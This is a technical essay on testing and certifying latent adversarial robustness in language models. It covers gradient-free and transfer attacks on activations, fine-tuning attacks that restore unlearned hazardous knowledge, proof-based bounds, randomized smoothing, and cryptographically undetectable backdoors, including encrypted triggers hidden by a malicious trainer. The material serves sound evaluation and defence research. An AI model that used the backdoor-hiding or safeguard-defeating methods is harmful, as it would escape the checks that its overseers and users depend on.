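Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the optimizer gap another name. They call it a model's "obscurity" to an attack. To measure it, they attacked defended classifiers with SPSA, the black-box attack that Gomes also used. It draws random vectors vᵢ whose components are all +1 or −1, then estimates the gradient as

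ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · [J(δ + c·vᵢ) − J(δ − c·vᵢ)] / 2c

Here J measures how bad the behaviour is, n is the number of random vectors and c is a small distance. SPSA measures how J changes over a finite distance, while an ordinary gradient gives the slope at a single point. This means SPSA can skip over small ripples in J, and it also works on components that have no derivative.

SPSA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, one of the looped image defences, from 75% to below 10%. SPSA can also support a defence's claim to robustness. A classifier trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of pictures withstood PGD but not SPSA. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on another defence, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. That check used 8,192 samples in each of 40 iterations, or at least 327,680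 evaluations per picture.

Hidden layers make the cost much worse. If a perturbation has d components, the cosine between SPSA's estimate and the true gradient is roughly

√(n / (n + d))

In Llama 2 7B, the activations for a 50-token prompt have about 200,000 components at each layer. If SPSA estimates the gradient from 100 random vectors, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.02. Raising it to 0.5 takes about 68,000 vectors, or 136,000 forward passes, for each attack step. PGD computes the exact gradient with one forward and one backward pass. A failed SPSA attack on the full space that uses a similar amount of compute to PGD is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

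The search becomes practical if the attacker confines it to a few directions. With 20 directions, the attacker can measure all 20 slopes with 40 forward passes. The attacker can also try long jumps, which help on a plateau, where the slope is near zero. In the gate example with ε = 5, a random perturbation in all 4,096 dimensions has essentially no chance of reaching the harmful state. If the span of the 20 directions happens to include u, the direction that opens the gate, about one random perturbation in 5,000 within that span reaches it.

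The attack's success then depends on choosing good directions. A jump along a single direction succeeds only if its cosine with u exceeds 0.7, because the attack needs to move 3.5 along u and can move only 5 in total. Reasonable candidates include the refusal direction, differences between the activations of refused and answered prompts, and the main directions in which activations vary across ordinary text. One successful jump disproves the claim that the model is robust throughout the ball, but a failed search covers only the directions tried, so the evaluator has to report them.

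### Perturbations from another model or prompt

An attacker can also reuse a perturbation that worked on another model or checkpoint instead of searching for a new one. For a model with latent adversarial training (LAT), the obvious source is the same model before that training, or one of its early checkpoints.

For example, before training raised the gate's threshold t and closed the gate at the starting point, PGD easily found a perturbation with u·h = 5. That perturbation still gives a score of almost 45 on the trained model, so transferring it exposes the vulnerability. If training had raised t above 4.5, the same perturbation would give a score below zero. The transfer therefore distinguishes a hidden vulnerability from a removed one, while PGD run on the trained model fails in both cases.

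A transferred perturbation that falls short can still be a useful starting point for PGD. Suppose the gate's threshold is 3 and the perturbation reaches u·h = 3.2. The score is only −3, but the gate is open and the gradient now points along u, so a few steps of PGD complete the attack. An evaluator should therefore test transferred perturbations directly and also start PGD from them.

Prompts that cause the bad behaviour can also supply starting points for the attack. Subtracting the activations of the prompt under test from those of such a prompt gives a perturbation towards a state that real text produces. This perturbation may be much longer than ε, in which case the attack starts from a shortened version. The method takes two forward passes and requires aligning the token positions, and the evaluator must already know at least one prompt that causes the behaviour.

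A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that passes each picture through a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. The defence kept 75% accuracy against perturbations computed on the undefended classifier, even though it used the same classifier weights. Running PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

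LAT could cause a similar mismatch by changing how the model represents a request. The old perturbation would then point in a meaningless direction, while a new one might succeed. The evaluator can estimate how much the representations have changed by comparing the two models' activations on ordinary text at the stated layer. The evaluator can also use checkpoints from throughout training, updating the perturbation with a few PGD steps at each one until reaching the final model.

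### Other layers and intermediate features

Robustness in one part of a network may not extend to other parts. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that image classifiers trained to resist perturbed images remained highly vulnerable at their hidden layers. If a language model is trained with LAT at four layers, the layers between those four are natural places to attack.

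A successful attack at layer 12 does not by itself disprove a robustness claim made for layer 16. The perturbation also changes the activations at layer 16, but usually at every later token position and by an amount that may exceed ε there. The evaluator can measure that change, and if it stays within the bound and reproduces the behaviour when added at layer 16, it disproves the claim for layer 16 too.

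Intermediate layers can also provide a better objective for an attack that still perturbs only the input. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) trained a small classifier on the features at a hidden layer of a defended image classifier, then altered images to make the small classifier fail. The altered images often fooled the whole network too. This worked on several defences that had resisted PGD on the final output, including neural level sets and Feature Scattering. Their hidden features were easy to disturb even though the loss at the output was nearly flat.

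In a language model, the attacker could perturb layer 16 as usual and measure the loss at layer 20:

minimize ‖h₂₀(δ) − h₂₀*‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here h₂₀(δ) is the layer 20 activation under the perturbation, and h₂₀* is the layer 20 activation on a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. The gradient does not pass through the layers above 20, so closed gates and saturated outputs there cannot interfere, though a closed gate between layers 16 and 20 still can.

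The attacker then has to let the model write a full response. Only a harmful response shows that the attack worked, regardless of how closely the intermediate activation matches its target. A failure may mean only that the target activation h₂₀* was unreachable or came from a prompt too different from the one being tested. Each additional layer requires another full attack, and training small classifiers, as LAFEAT does, adds a little more computation.

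### Small changes to the weights

Fine-tuning is the strong attack that needs the fewest resources on many defended models. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, comprising eight checkpoints from each of their eight unlearning methods and one public model. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack restored at least as much hazardous biology knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

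In one attack, the researchers took a single training step on 64 biology texts that the dataset's creators had classed as non-hazardous. This raised the score on hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A single step on such texts cannot teach that much, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

Fine-tuning took far less computation than the other attacks. Che and colleagues used 600 forward and 600 backward passes for their latent attack, and between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes for GCG, the token-level attack. They say their fine-tuning runs lasted 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, which is still few.

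Fine-tuning cannot disprove latent robustness, which is the claim that g(h + δ) behaves well for every perturbation δ in the ball. Fine-tuning replaces g with a different function, so a harmful response from the new function shows only that the original model's weights were close to weights that produce one. A small weight change can also alter the activations at every layer and position, on every prompt.

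There is one way to turn such a result into a latent attack. The attacker fine-tunes only the layers below the cut, so that f becomes f′ and g stays the same. The change in activations at the cut is then

δ = f′(x) − f(x)

Adding this δ to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model's output exactly, if the perturbation covers the answer's token positions as well as the prompt's. If the length of δ is at most ε, then δ is a witness. Penalizing that length during fine-tuning would make this more likely. The construction follows from the definitions, but the evaluator would still have to find out how often δ stays within a useful bound.

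Che and colleagues also proposed using attacks on activations and weights to predict how well a model will hold up against new prompt attacks. Across the 65 models, the success rates of the prompt attacks were highly correlated with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a second prompt attack added little information. Predictions of the worst prompt attack improved when they included attacks on activations or weights. With four attacks, the correlation was 0.83 instead of 0.77. The latent attack's success was also correlated with that of the prompt attacks.

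The evidence for prediction is narrower than the number of models suggests, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and all the models came from Llama 3 8B. On nine models trained for or against refusal, the researchers found no clear correlation between these attacks and the five standard prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

### Attacks designed around the defence

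An adaptive attack begins with a guess about why a particular defence works. A 2020 paper by Tramèr and three co-authors made adaptive attacks the standard for evaluating image defences. The attacker must study the defence and look for ways to defeat it, beyond running a fixed package. For language models, the re-evaluation of circuit breakers was also adaptive, as was the later attack whose objective was a measure of how harmful the response was instead of a stock opening.

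For LAT, the training procedure suggests which stronger attacks to try. If the trainer used 16 PGD steps, the evaluator should try many more. If the trainer perturbed only the prompt's positions, the answer's positions are worth attacking. The evaluator can also try differently worded targets if the training completions all came from one model, and attack other layers if training perturbed only a fixed set. Each attack tests one possible weakness, and even a failed attack gives some information about the defence.

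Such failures can support a defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found this with networks that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. It compared Hyperprior, an ordinary compression network, with CRDR, set to produce realistic reconstructions. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. All attacks ran for 10 steps except the last, which was tested on a tenth of the images.

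| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Perturbations from the classifier alone | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| PGD through the whole defence | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| Compression treated as doing nothing in the gradient | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| Gradient from a network trained to imitate the compression | 1.0% | 47.6% |
| PGD through the whole defence, 400 steps | 78.9% | 19.2% |

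Hyperprior masks its gradients. PGD had no effect on it, and replacing its gradients with random vectors made almost no difference, with 79.2% accuracy after 400 steps. The same control is easy to run in a latent attack. If PGD does no better with the model's gradients than with random vectors, those gradients contain no usable information.

For CRDR, unlike Hyperprior, the true gradients gave a stronger attack than either substitute, so the main explanation for Hyperprior's false robustness does not apply. The best attack designed for CRDR computed the gradient at a different realism setting and lowered accuracy only from 35.9% to 34.5%.

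Running PGD for more steps lowered accuracy far more than any of the more sophisticated changes to the attack. Accuracy was about 36% after 10 steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400, so the 10-step figure greatly overstated CRDR's robustness. But accuracy had almost levelled off by 400 steps, and a low-realism version of the same network kept only 7.7%. The evidence therefore supports a real benefit, though a much smaller one than the 10-step figure suggested.

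Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain CRDR's robustness. There is some reason to doubt this, because in their plots the loss varied about six times as much over a small region with either version of CRDR as with the classifier alone. This variation matters for the absolute level of robustness, even if it does not explain the difference between the two versions. The main comparison also used only PGD, so a random search might still find successful attacks that PGD missed.

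### The list that never ends

A defender can reasonably object that no number of failed attacks will ever be enough, because a critic can always ask for another. The objection is logically correct, since a finite list of searches cannot establish a claim about every point in a ball.

Some lists of attacks are more informative than others. Researchers have tested standard PGD training against new attacks for years, and estimates of its robustness have changed little. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of one widely tested CIFAR-10 classifier from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. It lowered the reported accuracy of several other defences by more than 30 points. An evaluator who had tried different kinds of attack on each defence would have had good reason to trust the 47.04% figure more than the others.

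A defender can also make vulnerabilities easier to find. Uesato and colleagues recommend choosing defences for which the evaluation would probably detect a vulnerability if there were one. Between two training methods with similar results, the one that leaves smooth, informative gradients is preferable because failed attacks on it are stronger evidence of robustness. By this standard, a defence that works only because attacking it takes a lot of compute has a weakness, since an attacker with more compute may break it.

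The track record of defences for image classifiers does not carry over to the hidden layers of language models, where no defence has survived years of varied attacks. For now, a report of latent robustness needs to include enough detail for others to continue searching for attacks that succeed.

### A minimum protocol for reporting latent robustness

The steps below combine the attacks into a proposal for testing a claim at one layer and one bound.

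1. State the claim. Give the model version, layer, token positions, norm and ε, and say whether ε limits each token's vector or the whole array. Express ε as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer too. Define the bad behaviour and how the judge recognizes it.
2. Run a gradient attack with adaptive steps, several restarts and at least two losses. Use many more steps than the defence used in training, keep the perturbation and the loss in 32-bit numbers, and plot the best loss against the number of steps.
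3. Repeat the attack with random vectors in place of gradients, to check that the gradients help.
4. Start further runs from perturbations found before the defence was applied, from checkpoints saved during training, and from activation differences based on prompts known to cause the behaviour.
5. Search without gradients in a small set of named directions, and report how many evaluations this took.
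6. Write down at least one guess about how the defence might be blocking the attacks, and test an attack designed around it.
7. Run all the same attacks on the model without the defence, and measure their power on planted vulnerabilities at the same layer and bound.
8. Count a prompt as broken if any attack succeeds, and report each attack separately as well. State how many responses the judge saw per prompt, and estimate its false positives on responses without a perturbation.
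9. Save every successful perturbation. Use a separate script to check its length and rerun it on the unmodified model at the precision used in deployment.
10. Report attacks at other layers and fine-tuning results separately, because they do not test the stated claim.

The number of prompts limits the conclusion even when every attack fails. With no successes on 100 prompts, the attacks' true success rate on similar prompts could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the attacks find only 60% of vulnerabilities, up to 5% of similar prompts could have a harmful perturbation within the bound.

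## Proofs of robustness, and vulnerabilities no search can find

An attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave inside the ball. A certificate gives an upper bound, so it can prove that the model is latently robust. Let J(δ) again measure how bad the behaviour is, let δ̂ be the perturbation that the attack found, and let U be the certified bound. Then

J(δ̂) ≤ max J(δ) ≤ U, with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

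Suppose behaviour counts as bad when J is positive. If J(δ̂) is positive, δ̂ is a witness that the model is not robust. If the upper bound U is zero or less, the model is robust, and no stronger attack can succeed. If J(δ̂) is zero or less but U is positive, we can't tell whether the model is robust, because the attack may be too weak or the upper bound too loose. The optimizer gap is at most U − J(δ̂), so it is zero when U equals J(δ̂).

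Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, compared proofs with attacks on a small transformer with two layers and 64-component vectors. They edited it to remove one skill and keep another, then proved that the removal holds for every embedding perturbation up to a size of 0.0091. PGD first broke the removal at 0.03. For two claims about the skill they kept, the proofs reached 0.0079 and 0.0098, and the attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1. The true limits are therefore uncertain by a factor of three to ten. If masked gradients had weakened PGD, the attack figures would overstate the true limits, but the proofs would still hold.

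Given enough time, an exact solver either finds an attack or proves that none exists, but exact solvers work only on tiny models. Uddin and colleagues' solver took 230 seconds to complete one proof on a simplified transformer with eight-component vectors and six-token inputs. With 12 components, it reached the five-minute time limit. Larger models need conservative methods. Any claim these methods certify is true, but they often fail to certify true claims. *Veriphi* (2026) runs quick attacks first and attempts a proof only if they fail.

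### Following the whole ball through the network

The simplest conservative method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each activation at the cut with a range of possible values, computes the range of every activation in the next layer, and continues to the output.

The gate from earlier shows why bounding the harm score can succeed where PGD fails. With ε = 2 the gate can't open, so the bound is −5, which proves robustness. With ε = 5 the bound is 15. PGD returns −5 in both cases. The perturbation that gives the largest bound, 5u, is also a successful attack here. In a larger network the bound may be too loose for its worst point to be a successful attack, but testing that point takes only one forward pass.

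Ranges quickly become loose. The calculation above used the L2 ball directly. Plain intervals first enclose the ball in a box that lets every component move by ε at once. If u is spread evenly over 4,096 components, the box for ε = 2 allows u·h to reach 128, and the bound on the score rises from −5 to 1,245.

Depth makes this worse because intervals don't record which activations move together. Suppose a layer reads x from the residual stream and adds −0.9x back. The result is 0.1x, so a range of −1 to 1 shrinks to −0.1 to 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats x and −0.9x as independent and returns −1.9 to 1.9. After ten such layers, the computed range is about 600 times as wide as the original, although the true range is close to zero.

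Linear bound propagation, of which CROWN is a standard version, avoids this error by bounding each activation with linear functions of the original perturbation, so the terms x and −0.9x cancel correctly. A zonotope, a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, also tracks how activations move together. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that linear layers transform a zonotope directly, while each curved function needs a linear approximation and an interval for the error. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line above it is 0.5 too high at zero. Such errors accumulate over thousands of units and many layers.

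Attention is even harder to certify because a head computes its attention weights by multiplying a query vector from one token by key vectors from others, and a latent attack can move both. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that when both can move and the tokens range over boxes, finding a single head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so an efficient algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist. The problem is easy if the query is fixed. Ataei's bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty, but they cover only one head at a time. Unless evaluators know how loose a bound can be, they can't tell whether a poor certificate is due to a loose bound or a fragile model, just as they can't tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the model is robust.

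### How large a model can be

The largest language models with published bounds of this kind appear to be versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved every component of the token embeddings by up to a small amount and checked whether this could change the token that a head attends to most, or the model's next token. The table gives the share of cases they certified and the share in which a strong attack found no change. The second share is an upper limit on what any method could certify. Layer numbers start at zero.

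| Model and claim | Largest change per component | Certified | No change found by attack | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), attention at layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, attention at layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), attention at layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 small, next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | Not tested |

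Adding one layer made CROWN almost useless. The rate in the last row, which looks best, falls to 40% over the full vocabulary. The perturbations are also small. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Each input took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium.

The results beyond layer 0 depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. The researchers found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate could miss a rare extreme for the same reasons that an attack could. A fully proven version of the error term exists but is looser.

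*BlockCert* (2025) handles a larger model, TinyLlama, by proving limits only on how strongly selected sublayers can amplify a change in their input. It claims no guarantee for the whole model. Bounds should be tighter when they start from a hidden layer rather than the embeddings, because fewer layers remain. They would be easiest to prove from the layers nearest the output, but a modest perturbation there can force the model to produce almost any word.

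### From one token to a whole answer

These bounds concern a single next token. To certify a whole answer generated by always choosing the most likely token, the evaluator could certify the first token, add it to the prompt, certify the next, and so on. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, a 50-token answer would pass about 0.5% of the time. When a step fails, the evaluator has to follow every token the model might have chosen instead. This standard is also stricter than necessary, because a harmless change of wording counts as a failure.

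For a fixed text, one set of bounds can limit the probability of the whole completion. A lower bound on good answers is more useful than an upper bound on one harmful answer, which does not limit the probability of other harmful answers. If a certificate shows that a short list of complete refusals always has a total probability of at least 0.99, then all other responses together have at most 0.01, without any need to define harm. However, few models refuse in such predictable words, and the method only suits prompts that call for a refusal.

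In all other cases, the certificate needs an exact definition of bad behaviour. Uddin and colleagues could prove that a skill was gone because a simple program could test for it, for example by checking whether an input contained more opening than closing quotation marks. They acknowledge that real harmful capabilities have no such test. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that generated text meets a formal constraint, but it explores possible continuations, not perturbations. If a second language model judges the answers, the proof applies to that model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

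### Randomized smoothing at a hidden layer

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without tracing the ball through the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for classifiers. To apply it to activations, the evaluator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every component of h, lets the model respond, and has a judge label the response safe or harmful. The smoothed model's verdict is the more common label. If responses are safe with probability p, the verdict stays safe for every perturbation shorter than

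R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, R is about 2.33.

A perturbation δ shifts the noise distribution. It does the most damage if the harmful states all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The probability of a safe response then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = R. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds regardless of the network's size or gradients.

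The gate has exactly this flat boundary. With σ = 1, a noisy u·h exceeds 3.5 with probability 0.00023, and the formula gives R = 3.5, the true distance to the nearest harmful state. With 100,000 samples, about 23 of them harmful, an evaluator could certify a radius of about 3.3 at 99.9% confidence. Random perturbations of length 5 missed the gate, but the smoothing noise reaches it because the noise is far longer and moves the state by about 1 along u.

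The length of the noise is the main obstacle to using the method. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about √4096 = 64, which is 27 times the certified radius of 2.33, and changing σ doesn't change this ratio. The model might tolerate such noise on an activation vector of length 320, but the noise would overwhelm a vector of length 50. If the evaluator perturbs 50 tokens together, the total length of the noise rises to about 450, while the certified radius for the whole array is still 2.33.

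Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers on noisy images to make them more accurate on such images, but the classifiers still lost accuracy. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy was 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 1, the researchers could certify only 12% of images as correctly classified within a radius of 3.

The proof also covers only the smoothed model. The original model might still fail at a perturbation of length 0.5 if the harmful region is too small for the noise to hit often. For the certificate to apply, a developer has to deploy the noisy model and take a majority vote over its responses to each prompt. Even then, a safe verdict means only that harmful responses are in the minority. In the example with p = 0.99, as many as 9% of noisy responses could be harmful under a perturbation of length 1, and 37% under one of length 2. Guaranteeing that the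 share stays below 5% reduces the certified radius from 2.33 to 0.68.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies two further problems for generative models. Smoothing applies to classes, so the method needs something like the judge above to sort text outputs into classes. A certificate can also take tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. Certifying a radius of 2.33 with σ = 1 at 99.9% confidence takes at least 688 complete responses, even if the judge flags none of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the radius cannot exceed 2.05, however many samples the evaluator draws.

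That work certifies robustness to changes in images rather than in activations. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a latent defence by adding noise to a language model's embeddings, though it describes the method as analogous to randomized smoothing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Where no proof is available, more testing may not help. Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic test of a network's outputs can establish that a skill is gone. Three ReLUs can produce a spike narrow enough to fit between the points of any finite test set. One of their edited networks passed at 40,401 test points, yet the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training produced similar pockets in three of 160 small networks, each covering less than two millionths of the input space. An exact solver with access to the weights found all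 of them.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that access to a classifier's weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor. They consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor without the key, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe.

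Their first construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. The trainer adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's output. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer writes a valid signature into the input's least important digits.

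The second construction hides the backdoor in a classifier's random weights. In some classifiers, the hidden layer has random weights and only the output layer is trained. The trainer draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
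|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers | Any | One hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU units |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine), or sparse PCA is hard (ReLU) |
| Black-box tester, who sees only outputs | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| White-box tester, who has the weights | May notice the circuit, but cannot find an input that triggers it | Cannot tell the network from an honest one |
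| After seeing one triggered input | Still cannot trigger others | Can trigger every input |

Suppose an honest training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. Adding a signature backdoor to one of them gives every input an adversarial example, but the classifier still looks just as robust to every efficient black-box tester. Such a tester's attack would fail every time, even if the same attack had found every flaw that an evaluator planted.

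The white-box result also limits certificates. Consider an efficient certifier that reads the weights, never certifies a false claim, and uses a radius large enough to include the trainer's perturbations. It must reject networks with the random-weight backdoor. If it often accepted honestly trained networks, its verdicts would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. It must therefore reject nearly all honestly trained networks too, however robust they are. This argument does not apply to randomized smoothing, which certifies a modified model rather than the original.

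### What carries over to activations

A latent attacker can avoid the signature problem. Suppose the checking circuit ends in one activation that is 1 for a valid signature and 0 otherwise. An attacker who perturbs activations before the circuit has to forge a signature or disrupt the check, but one who perturbs activations at its output can add 1 to that activation. The relaxed adversary was meant to have this advantage against the RSA-2048 switch. PGD may still miss this perturbation if the next gate is closed, but trying each of 4,096 components in both directions takes only 8,192 runs. The trainer could respond by making the valid signal larger than ε.

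In a hypothetical harder case, the network has no switch to flip. Its weights store harmful instructions in encrypted form, and the trigger supplies the decryption key. An attacker who perturbs activations before the decryption step would have to write the correct 128-bit key into them. A nearly correct key produces gibberish, so the loss doesn't fall as the attacker gets closer to the right one. The perturbation ball might contain the right perturbation, which would make the model vulnerable, but no feasible search would find it. An attacker who perturbs activations after the decryption step could force the model to write particular words, but would have to supply the harmful content.

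This would be a literal version of the "encrypted" Agent in the debate over latent adversarial training. Ordinary training is far less likely to produce cryptography than a closed gate, so the example matters mainly when the trainer is malicious.

A latent attack treats h as the input to g, the layers above the cut, so the white-box theorem would apply directly only if g were one of the random-weight networks it covers. In a language model, g is many layers deep and gradient descent has trained all of it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the theorem's backdoors can survive that kind of training, and whether one backdoor can be both undetectable to a white-box tester and impossible to copy from examples.

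### Defences that do not depend on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing a backdoor or removing its effect, without trying to find it. A client could demand cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but would also have to control the random numbers, since the second construction changes only those. Further training is a less dependable defense. They show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss. A client would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

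The third option is to average the classifier's output over random noise, as in randomized smoothing. This works even on a maliciously built network if the noise is much larger than the backdoor's perturbation. But a trainer who knows the noise level σ in advance can design a backdoor that uses a larger perturbation or tolerates the noise.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to a language model's weights as well as its inputs, and certifies, at a stated confidence level, that its predictions withstand backdoor triggers up to a stated size. Uddin and colleagues cite *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which proves that black-box tests cannot distinguish a robust model from one whose hidden bad behaviour returns after a single harmless fine-tuning update.
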